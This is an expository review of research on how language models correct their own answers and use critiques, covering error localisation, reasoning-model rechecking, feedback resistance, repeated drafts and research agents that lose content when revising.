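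Huang and colleagues had a different complaint about *Self-Refine*. In the task with the list of concepts, the instruction to use all of them was clear in the feedback stage but not in the first prompt. When they stated it clearly in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, compared with 67.0% after self-correction in the original experiment. Applying self-correction to these better drafts reduced coverage to 75.1%.

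They also compared self-correction with generating the same number of independent answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% on school maths with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither found a worthwhile gain in maths from self-correction without outside help, and Huang and colleagues accept that it might work for style or safety, where a model can judge its output more accurately.

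### Finding the mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For most of the puzzles, annotators without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. Software marked most of the solutions to a puzzle about matching brackets. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first wrong step, or correctly reported no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

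When Tyen and colleagues asked models for a verdict on every step instead of one verdict on the whole solution, the models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none. The researchers suggest that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistakes. Software removed the wrong step and everything after it, and the model wrote a different step and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

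| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |

Knowing the mistake's location helped the model a lot, but "can correct them" overstates the result. The model failed to repair most of its wrong answers in every puzzle, even after software had removed the mistake. The random restarts also repaired a fair number, so some of the success came from having another try.

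The losses in the last column occur because a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. They matter most for accurate models. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise accuracy on the object puzzle to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%. The calculation is rough because they had only 45 right answers for that puzzle, and the 6.7% loss comes from three of them.

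*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggle to find the first mistake in a maths solution, even with a reference solution to compare it with.

A model can sometimes fix a mistake without first recognising it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong answers to school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 answers as wrong, but fixed 43 when asked to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of 168 and fixed 45. Haiku probably fixed many of its answers by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 may not have been much better at detecting errors, because every answer in the test was wrong and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

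The most recent evidence separates detecting a wrong answer, locating the error and repairing it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and common-sense questions, having them write one step of reasoning at a time. The researchers used an answer key to identify wrong answers. For each one, the model named its first faulty step, and software restarted it from just before that step. The models corrected 34% more wrong answers this way than when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text.

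Larger models were fairly good at this. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of restarts began before the first error, and those restarts were on average 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as ones that left the error in place. Some of that difference may be because errors in easier problems are easier to find and fix. The researchers also had no human labels for the errors and relied on three Claude models to locate them.

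Without the answer key, the models had to judge whether an answer was wrong, which Samanta and colleagues consider the main remaining obstacle. The models flagged about 76% of wrong answers but also about 25% of right ones, and they got worse at recognising right answers in later rounds. Overall, they repaired 10.8% of the answers that started wrong and broke 3.9% of those that started right. By the accuracy formula, self-correction at those rates raises accuracy only for a model that initially gets fewer than about 73% of its answers right.

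### Five turns without feedback

School maths and puzzles have short answers that are right or wrong, but REFINEBENCH also includes essays and legal problems. In its self-correction test, Lee and colleagues gave models no feedback. Each model could revise its answer up to four times or stop sooner.

From the first turn to the fifth, the share of problems that models passed changed by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best final score, but it rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. On average, the models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, when most of their answers were still failing. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer improved its scores on every turn but didn't make it gain much more from revising. With critiques from the checklist, the same 34 models gained between 22 and 85 points.

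Law was a partial exception. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in maths. A model's ability to self-correct evidently varies by subject, though the reason is unclear.

When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the whole checklist, the models' final scores rose by about 44 points, with about nine tenths of each gain coming in the first revision. This is the paper's main evidence that the models had been unable to identify what to fix.

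Huang and colleagues' objection to *Self-Refine* also applies to this result. The checklist included information that the original prompt didn't, including parts of some solutions. A model given the checklist before writing its first draft might have scored just as well without revising. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models had overlooked faults they could have recognised.

The researchers could examine more closely how self-correction fails in DeepSeek-R1 because they could read its reasoning. After the first turn, the amount of reasoning fell by 69.7%, and expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a new approach, became much rarer. On a problem about throwing balls into boxes, R1's reasoning covered several methods in the first turn. By the third turn, it only checked whether the earlier solution was consistent and concluded that no real changes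 were necessary.

In the first revision, 96% of R1's grades stayed the same, while 2.6% went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. The second revision was much less stable, with 19.1% going from right to wrong and 8.1% from wrong to right. R1 could apparently approve its earlier answer and still fail to preserve it. Perhaps it left things out when rewriting the answer, but that is a guess.

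### Correction during reasoning

When R1 writes "wait" in its first turn, it is correcting itself before answering. Many people credit this behaviour for the success of reasoning models. It is different from revising a finished answer, and a model that corrects itself well before answering may leave fewer mistakes to find afterwards.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the reasoning that eight reasoning models did between first reaching a possible answer to a maths problem and committing to a final one. In over 90% of cases, this reasoning confirmed the answer the model already had. It usually changed a wrong answer to a right one less than 2% of the time. It used 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

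Those percentages make the models look worse at correcting themselves than they were, because many of the first answers were right and should have been confirmed. The study also doesn't count mistakes a model fixed before stating any answer. Even so, the gain is small for so much computation. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would presumably have been more useful.

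d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach at any point in the reasoning. They examined more than a million solutions from mostly small models and found such changes in only about 6.3%. Solutions with a change were usually less accurate. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 28.2% of the maths solutions with a change were right, compared with 66.1% of the others.

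A model is more likely to change course when its solution is already going wrong, so this doesn't mean that changing course made the answers worse. When the researchers compared a smaller Qwen model's solutions to the same problem, the gap in maths shrank from about 18 points to 8, though that still gives no sign that the changes helped.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran the smaller model a second time with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Its maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. A fresh attempt without that line would have scored about the same as the first on average, so the instruction seems to have helped. But their counts imply that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose only because most of the first answers were wrong.

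How a model rechecks its work also matters. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes most checking after an answer as shallow, and reports that prompting for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had failed. All those cases started out wrong, so the figure doesn't count any right answers that the same prompt would make wrong.

Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on when it is told about it. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts into a model's reasoning to signal that it contained an error. When prompted during its first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1% of the time and a fake one 32.4% of the time. Once it had moved on to alternative solutions, fake corrections and refusals became more common than real corrections.

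Models may be unable to correct some errors, however they check their work. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that self-correction can fix a wrong line of reasoning when the model is already able to continue it successfully. If the model lacks a fact that the problem depends on, more thinking is unlikely to supply it.

### When self-correction helps

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work in general. It identified some circumstances in which self-correction does work, and later studies mostly support those findings.

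One case is when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The survey's example is a request to list politicians born in New York. A model may struggle to produce an accurate list, but it can check each name with a separate question. The flatmate summary is similar, since a model can compare each fact with the post.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest newer evidence. In one task, models must find true or false values that satisfy every part of a logical formula, which is hard, but they can check the values by going through the formula once. Another task uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer may take as much knowledge as finding it. Self-correction raised the scores of all five models on both tasks. The table shows repair and break rates for four of the models, calculated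 from the published results.

| Model | Formulas: repaired | Formulas: broken | Exam: repaired | Exam: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |

On the formulas, the models repaired at least half of their wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones, which they could hardly have done without checking. On the exam, they changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, but their scores still rose by 2.5 to 7 points because so few answers were right at first. They repaired 10% to 19% of their wrong answers, about what they would get by guessing again among five to ten options, so the exam gains are poor evidence of self-correction.

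Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within a varied set of reasoning tasks, where self-correction helped more when two model judges had rated the task easy to verify. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

Self-correction also helps when the model can consult something reliable, such as a search engine or the result of running its code, though it is then no longer correcting itself unaided. According to the survey, some studies let the model search the web only while revising. A fair test would also let it search before writing the draft. Running code avoids this problem because the code must be written before it can be run.

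The third circumstance is training. According to the survey, fine-tuning a model to write feedback can make self-correction work, but many of these methods used more than 100,000 examples. Some studies also trained the reviser more heavily than the model that wrote the drafts, which exaggerates the benefit of revising. Reinforcement learning is another option when a program can grade the results.

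Showing a model many examples of rechecking doesn't necessarily teach it to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions that reached the right answer and then kept checking it. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from correcting them afterwards.

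## Correct critiques that models ignore or apply in part

A correct critique usually helps a model, but many faults remain after the revision. A model may make only half of the requested changes, or describe the fix accurately and then repeat its old answer.

### Ten retries with help from the answer key

*Feedback Friction* attempts to measure this with the best possible critiques. It covers nine tasks, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA), trivia and multiplication. The five models that attempted them date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest was Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

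In one of the paper's examples, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The solver calculates 58 − 23 = 35, but then subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56. A program compares this with the answer key and finds it wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, which has the answer key and all the earlier attempts, writes a critique explaining that the 2 should be subtracted from 35. Software masks the final answer, and the solver, given the whole history, tries again and correctly answers 33. If it had been wrong again, it would have received another critique, up to a limit of ten retries.

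Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four retries, then much more slowly. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the attainable level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

The researchers define that level, the *target accuracy*, as the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. They don't give a formula, but they link it to their classification of the remaining errors. The target seems to excuse a model for any problem that it failed for some reason other than misusing good feedback:

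target accuracy = 100% − share of problems left unsolved for other reasons

The GPQA results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking fit this reading. The paper attributes 85.7% of the model's unsolved questions to the model itself and 14.3% to poor feedback, which matches six and one out of seven questions. The model's final score would then be 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, and the target would be 197 out of 198, or 99.5%. The 3-point gap is at the bottom of the reported range.

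To classify the errors, the researchers gave o4-mini the first five rounds of attempts and critiques on each unsolved problem. In a sample, its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. The table shows the share of unsolved problems that o4-mini attributed to *feedback resistance*, where the critique was good but the model attempting the problem failed to use it.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
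|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Most of the other failures came from poor critiques, which GPT-4.1 mini sometimes wrote even when given the correct answer. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15 to 25 points is only about five to seven problems.

### Unwilling or unable

The instructions given to o4-mini define "resistance" as a failure "to incorporate feedback properly". This is broader than the name suggests, because it covers a model that accepts the critique and then gets the next calculation wrong, as well as one that rejects the critique. The instructions also included a separate label for problems beyond the model's knowledge, which o4-mini seems to have chosen rarely. However, it's hard to tell from a failed solution whether the model could have done better.

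A geometry problem from the paper illustrates the difficulty. The task is to find the probability that a random point inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is cut into four equal quarters, each quarter has the rectangle's centre at one corner and a corner of the rectangle diagonally opposite. The points equally far from those two form a straight line through the middle of the quarter, which divides it in half.

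Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed the region around the centre was a rectangle with sides half as long. According to the critique, this assumption was wrong and the region's edges generally slant. When the researchers asked whether it had updated its understanding, the model answered yes and correctly restated the point about slanting edges. In its second attempt, it mentioned those edges, then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

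The researchers put such questions to all the solvers. More than 95% of the replies said that the model understood the critique, and more than 96% said that it would update its view. The researchers conclude that models state an intention and then fail to carry it out. That describes the rectangle case well, but it doesn't show that the model was able to make the correction, because the critique identified the false assumption and left the rest of the geometry to the solver.

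Inability is the more natural explanation for one of the multiplication tasks, where models had to treat the numbers as base 16. No model got above 20% after ten retries, although the critiques left the intermediate products visible and masked only the final sum. The two Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication with those products hidden. They could evidently use this kind of critique when they could do the arithmetic. (GPT-4.1 mini's critiques were also less reliable in base 16, which lowers the target there.)

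Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence that inability isn't the only reason models fail to correct their answers. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it understood nothing in the critique. But the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options for many rounds.

The researchers tried to stop the models from repeating earlier answers. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did little by itself. They then had the two Llama 4 models write 25 answers in each round, discarded any that repeated an earlier final answer, and picked one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, they picked one of those. Accuracy rose on every task they tried but stayed below the target. On GPQA, the questions that remained unsolved must mostly be ones where all 25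 answers were rejected options, round after round. Some of the gain may come from lucky guessing, because excluding earlier answers helps even a model that has learned nothing from the critique.

Another set of results in the paper helps to separate the two explanations, though the researchers use it for a different purpose. They had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback. On 257 MMLU Pro questions, it was right less than 10% of the time. Critiques repaired 67% of its wrong first answers to these questions, compared with 83% for the other 932 (calculated from the published counts). So lack of ability explains part of the shortfall.

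Lack of ability doesn't explain all the failures. Llama 3.3 could answer 887 of the questions correctly at least a fifth of the time, but 16 of these were still unsolved after the full run of critiques. Ten fresh attempts would have left about three unsolved. Poor critiques may account for a few of the 16, but on the others the model apparently did worse with its old answers and the critiques in view than it would have done starting fresh. One possible cause is that the solver ran at temperature zero, which removes the variation that helps fresh attempts.

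A model that appears to resist a critique may sometimes be right. The paper illustrates resistance with a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug. The critique hinted that another cereal came first, and the model answered wheat again. This is wrong according to the answer key, but histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico.

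### What predicts a failure to change

The researchers tested several possible causes of resistance. The only one that held up was confidence, and it depends on how they measured it.

Their main measure is *semantic entropy*, which reflects how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled 50 responses to the same prompt and grouped them by final answer. If *p*ᵢ is the estimated probability of answer *i*, the entropy is

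*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*Feedback Friction* concludes that wrong answers are hard to correct when the model is confident in them. It bases this on the entropy of the model's answers, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if it is equally likely to give either of two. After critiques, almost none of the wrong answers were corrected at the lowest entropies, compared with 40% to 80% at higher ones.

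That may be right, but the entropy was measured on samples whose prompt already contained the critique. A model stuck on one wrong answer after reading a critique will have low entropy almost by definition, so low entropy is partly just another description of the problem. A different measure, the probability the model gave to the words of its first answer, avoids this. It predicted whether that answer was right, but not whether critiques would help. Gains on GPQA were largest at moderate confidence, and gains on trivia questions followed no clear pattern.

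Familiarity with the subject also made no consistent difference to how easily Llama 3.3 corrected its answers to factual questions. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject had appeared in its training data. Longer problems weren't harder to correct. Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, though its initial score on six-digit was lower.

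The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one model failed, all three failed only one. On GPQA, all three failed 2 of 29. The overlap was larger on AIME, at 5 of 14, because the problems are hard enough that several models fail for the same reason. Elsewhere, the failures seem to come more from each model getting stuck on its own earlier mistake than from a shared set of impossible questions.

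### How much of a critique the revision addresses

A wrong final answer doesn't show how much of the critique the model used. Yen and colleagues examined this directly in newer models, using tasks where an attempt can meet some requirements but not others.

Their measure, Seq@K, is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The usual alternative, Pass@K, is the share it solves at least once in K separate attempts without feedback. The gain from feedback is Seq@5 − Seq@1, and the gain from more attempts alone is Pass@5 − Pass@1.

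Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, these two gains were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.08. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.47 to 0.31), partly because 11 of the combinations gained nothing from extra attempts. However, on 30 instruction-following tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest Pass@5 of seven models, at 50%, but solved every task when it could see which requirements it had missed.

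The choice of measure can matter to someone picking a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tests four models on ten programming tasks and then uses the best one, with feedback, on new tasks. On one benchmark, choosing by Pass@5 led to an average success rate of 70.8%, while choosing by Seq@3 led to 96.8% at a slightly lower testing cost.

To find out what the revisions changed, the researchers closely read 14 unhelpful ones and used them to write instructions for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude listed each change that the feedback requested, then judged whether the next attempt made it, quoting the attempt as evidence. The researchers didn't tell Claude which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed.

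| What the revision addressed | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None of the remaining requests | 186 | 22% |
| Some of them, at least in part | 289 | 34% |
| All of them | 367 | 44% |

A second model, Claude Sonnet, labelled a sample of 165 and chose the same category 80% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the tasks that required specialist knowledge, where it can be hard to tell whether a revision has met a request. No person checked the labels.

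The 22% also overstates how often a typical piece of feedback has no effect, because tasks and models that did poorly contribute more revisions to the count. A run ends at the first success, so a model that fixes everything at once contributes one revision, while a model that stays stuck can contribute four.

Partial revisions often come close to the request without meeting it. In the strength-coach task, where the refusal has to cite the user's gender, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused on every attempt and reworded the refusal each time, but it kept giving his netball team as the reason. The critic in these runs asked questions instead of stating the fix, so the model may not have worked out what change was needed.

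In programming, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did, and these two models also solved the most tasks from failed tests.

In one of these failures, the task is to write a function that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and a second function that does the same for several accounts. The prompt mistakenly gives both the name `below_zero`. The tests call the second one `any_account_below_zero`, a name that appears nowhere in the prompt. After the first attempt fails, the feedback shows the failed call, including that name.

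Qwen3 Coder Flash used the name `below_zero` in its first attempt and submitted the same code for its second and third. In the fourth, it pointed out the mismatch and attributed it to "a copy-paste error in the main problem header", but kept the old name. The fifth attempt was identical to the first. Sonnet 4.6 also used a wrong name at first, but it corrected the name in its second attempt without changing the logic, and passed.

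Unlike the rectangle problem, this one required no further reasoning once Qwen had noticed the mismatch. It only had to type a different name, which it could certainly do. The feedback may have misled Qwen by ending with an instruction to "fix the general logic" when the logic was fine. Even so, the fourth attempt is a very clear case of a model identifying a fault from feedback and failing to fix it.

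### Going back to an earlier draft

Qwen's return to its first attempt is a common pattern. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a program checked each draft against word counts and other rules and reported every remaining violation, yet most of the failed runs repeated an earlier draft. They counted a repeat only if an unsuccessful draft matched an earlier one character for character.

| Task | Failed runs | Repeated an earlier draft | Ended with the same draft three times |
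|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Word placement | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| Sentence limits | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% |

Other runs ended with the model alternating between two, three or four drafts. A model that is bad at counting words will often miss an exact length, but that doesn't explain why it would resubmit a text the program has just rejected. The strongest models rarely failed, so these percentages mostly describe the weaker ones.

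Repetition is also a sign that a run is unlikely to recover. Jiang and colleagues examined whether 6,274 exact-length runs that were still unfinished after four revisions succeeded in the next four. After adjusting for the model, the size of the remaining error and the progress so far, they estimated that the odds of success for a run whose revisions had all been repeats were about 5% of those for a run with no repeats (95% interval 2% to 13%). Repeats may not cause the later failure, since a model might repeat itself because it can't do the task. Still, a repeated draft is a good reason for a user to stop and try something else.

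A model may keep returning the same draft because the earlier drafts and critiques stay in the prompt and it continues the pattern. Deleting that history might help. To test this, the researchers took exact-length runs that had started to repeat and continued each one in two ways, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The table shows how removing the history changed the results, in percentage points.

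| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft broke the repetition | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit changed the length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Model repeated itself again later | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Model eventually completed the task | +10.8 | +5.0 |

Removing the history helped these models by breaking the repetition, but they still failed most of the tasks. Llama completed only 21.7% and GLM 8.3%.

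The benefit also doesn't extend to every model and task. In 868 further cases with Gemma, Qwen and Falcon models on the other two kinds of task, the effect on breaking the repetition ranged from a 36-point gain to a 61-point loss. Final success changed by at most about 6 points, excluding one combination with only 11 cases.

Yen and colleagues tried a milder version, replacing the earlier attempts with a summary. This made little difference on programming or instruction-following tasks, but it lowered success by 14.4 points on medical questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on the tasks that required specialist knowledge.

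These losses probably occur because the history sometimes contains information the model still needs. Jiang and colleagues' program reports every current violation, so an old report adds little. A critic of a medical answer, by contrast, may mention a requirement once and drop it when the model complies. Without that exchange in its history, the model may stop complying. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that a developer who clears the history should give the model a list of everything critics have asked for.

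### Whether models defend their own drafts

Models might resist criticism of their own text, as people often do. Researchers have found that models acting as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. If the same preference affected revision, it would help explain why models keep returning to old drafts, and giving the critique to a different model would be a simple remedy.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction. For each draft, they found one small edit that the program confirmed would fix the violation without breaking any other instruction. Then they asked two models whether to accept the edit. One had written the draft and was still in the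 same conversation. The other came from a different family and saw the text only as "a draft response".

The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the correct edits, and the outside models rejected 20.4%. If models were defending their own drafts, the writers' rate would be expected to be the higher one. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the writers' rate runs from 12.9 points lower than the outside models' rate to 2.7 points higher).

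This is good evidence against a strong tendency for these models to defend their drafts, but a modest one could still exist. The four models that wrote the drafts each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits to their own text. Rejection rates from the outside models that judged those same drafts varied much more, from 8.8% for one writer's drafts to 43.6% for another's. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which outside model judged which draft. Guey and Bougault point out that having every other model judge every draft would have solved this. They also used mid-tier models, because stronger ones break too few of these instructions, and they didn't test edits to style or argument, where a model's preference for its own text seems more likely to matter.

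The experiment separates accepting a correction from carrying it out, because the edits were already written and the models only had to approve them. The models approved about 85% of the edits. If models accept corrections this readily in general, most of the failures in the other studies probably happen later, when the model has to turn the critique into new text.

In 38 of the 39 cases where an author model rejected a correct edit, its stated reason was a flaw in the edit. In only one case was it a preference for the original. One of the rejected edits added a required name to a limerick but broke the rhyme scheme. The program checked for the name but not the rhyme, so the model may have been right to reject the edit.

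## Revisions that change more than the critique asked

A model can make the requested change and still leave the draft worse by also changing something else. *Over-application* means changing more than the critique asked, or applying the critique where it doesn't belong. For example, a reviser might add the instalments to the flatmate summary but drop the deposit, which was correct. Rewording every sentence while keeping all the facts does less harm, but the reader has to check the whole summary again. If the reader asks for a summary without any sums of money, a model over-applies the comment when it also leaves the prices out of its next summary, which is about choosing a laptop. Some models also cut more words than a critique requested, which is a simple form of over-application.

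### Research reports that lose content

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* provides the most detailed measurements of damage. It tests five *deep research agents* released in 2025, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents answered 266 research questions, each with a rubric of points that a good report should cover. A judge model scored each point as absent (0), partly covered (0.5) or fully covered (1).

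The researchers then picked one point at random from those that the report had not fully covered, and had a model turn it into a casual comment. For example, one comment asks for a part explaining how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one. The agent revised its report with this comment in view, and the judge scored the new version against the whole rubric. The study defines two rates:

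- The *incorporation rate* is the share of the points raised in the comment that the new report covers fully.
- The *break rate* is the share of points the old report covered at least partly whose score went down.

A point that slips from full to partial coverage therefore counts as broken, just like one that disappears.

The researchers also tried comments about format, such as a request for a glossary, which shouldn't affect the content. In a third condition, they told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it.

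| Agent | Made the content change | Broke: content comment | Broke: format comment | Broke: no specific comment | Mean break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | 19.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 16.3% |

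The paper's abstract reports a loss of 16–28%, which looks too low next to the column for content comments. The abstract's range matches the last column, calculated by averaging each agent's break rates over all three conditions, including the one with no specific comment. Someone who comments on the content should expect a loss of 24–39%.

At those rates, a successful fix can easily lose more coverage than it adds. Suppose a report fully covers 12 of 20 equally important points. Adding the requested point gains one, but breaking 30% of the 12 loses 3.6 if they disappear, or 1.8 if they become partially covered. After content comments, four of the agents lost coverage on all three sets of questions, by 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points. DR Tulu's coverage stayed roughly the same.

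Most of these losses seem to be real. Two of the researchers examined 30 broken points, before and after revision, and agreed with the judge about 96% of the time. It's less clear how much the comment itself contributes to the losses. An agent that researches the question again and writes a new report, even without a comment, will miss some points from the old one by chance, and the study has no such reports for comparison.

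In one example, a user asked an agent to vary the sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent added livelier phrases, including "a digital Sherlock Holmes", but dropped the article's closing point about the company's plans to expand beyond government work.

The Sonar agent also dropped citations when it revised. After it was asked only to reflect, 68% of its reports had none, which made every claim in them harder to check, including the claims it had not changed.

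### Further rounds, longer comments and two remedies

More rounds of comments didn't reliably repair the damage. On 75 of the questions, the researchers continued to a third revision, with a new comment each time. In that third revision, the agents still broke about 20% to 30% of the covered points. Three of them gradually improved their reports, while Sonar and Tongyi improved little or got worse. All five finished 9 to 26 points below a hypothetical agent that made every requested change and broke nothing.

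The agents also undid their own earlier fixes. Sonar continued to make about 90% of the changes requested in the latest comment. But by the third revision, its report retained only 66% of all the changes requested so far, even though the earlier comments were still in its prompt.

Raising several faults in one comment worked better. The agents still made most of the requested changes, and their break rates fell as the number of faults rose. The researchers suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix, but part of the decline may come from how breaks are measured. A partly covered point counts among those that can break, and naming it in the comment makes it likely to improve instead. Even so, coverage rose with the number of faults for every agent, so a user with three complaints would probably do better to send them together.

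The researchers tried two remedies on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the comment into a step-by-step edit plan, and software added an instruction to follow only those steps. In the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the small model that did very well on REFINEBENCH, was given access to web search and revised the report in place of the agent.

| Agent | Remedy | Broke: content comment | Change in coverage (points) | Broke: format comment |
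|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | 29.6% | −3.7 | 19.1% |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | 14.5% |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu | None | 25.6% | +0.6 | 13.1% |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | 12.1% |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | 12.6% |

(The change in coverage is for content comments.)

The paper concludes that these remedies fall short. That is fair for format comments, where they made little difference, and for citations. The share of the OpenAI agent's cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30.4 points with the separate reviser and by 22.2 points with no remedy. But the break rate for content comments fell by nearly two thirds, which is a large improvement for such a simple change. A small general-purpose model also preserved the reports better than the agents that wrote them, which suggests that much of the damage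 comes from how those agents work.

A stronger agent may not solve the problem. In a test on only ten questions, OpenAI's o3 agent lost 19.1% of the points its earlier draft had covered when it revised in response to comments on content. Newer agents may do better.

### Fixing one requirement and breaking another

Shorter answers lose less when revised, but a small loss can still matter when an answer has to meet every requirement. Yen and colleagues found that some revisions addressed all the feedback but broke another requirement. This was most common in instruction-following and specialist-knowledge tasks, where answers have to meet many requirements, and less common in programming.

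In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. It wrote its own critiques with the rubric in view. Fourteen requirements passed on every attempt, while these four came and went:

| Requirement | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag damaging generalisations about groups | Failed | Met | Failed | Failed | Met |
| Flag discriminatory interview questions | Failed | Failed | Met | Met | Met |
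| Don't rewrite seriously unethical content | Failed | Failed | Met | Met | Failed |
| Use the three set status labels | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met | Met |

GPT-5.2 met each of the four requirements at some point, but never all in the same attempt. On its last attempt it finally dealt with the generalisations, but it also suggested replacement wording for material it should have referred to someone else. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a different requirement on each of its first three attempts at the same task, then passed on the fourth.

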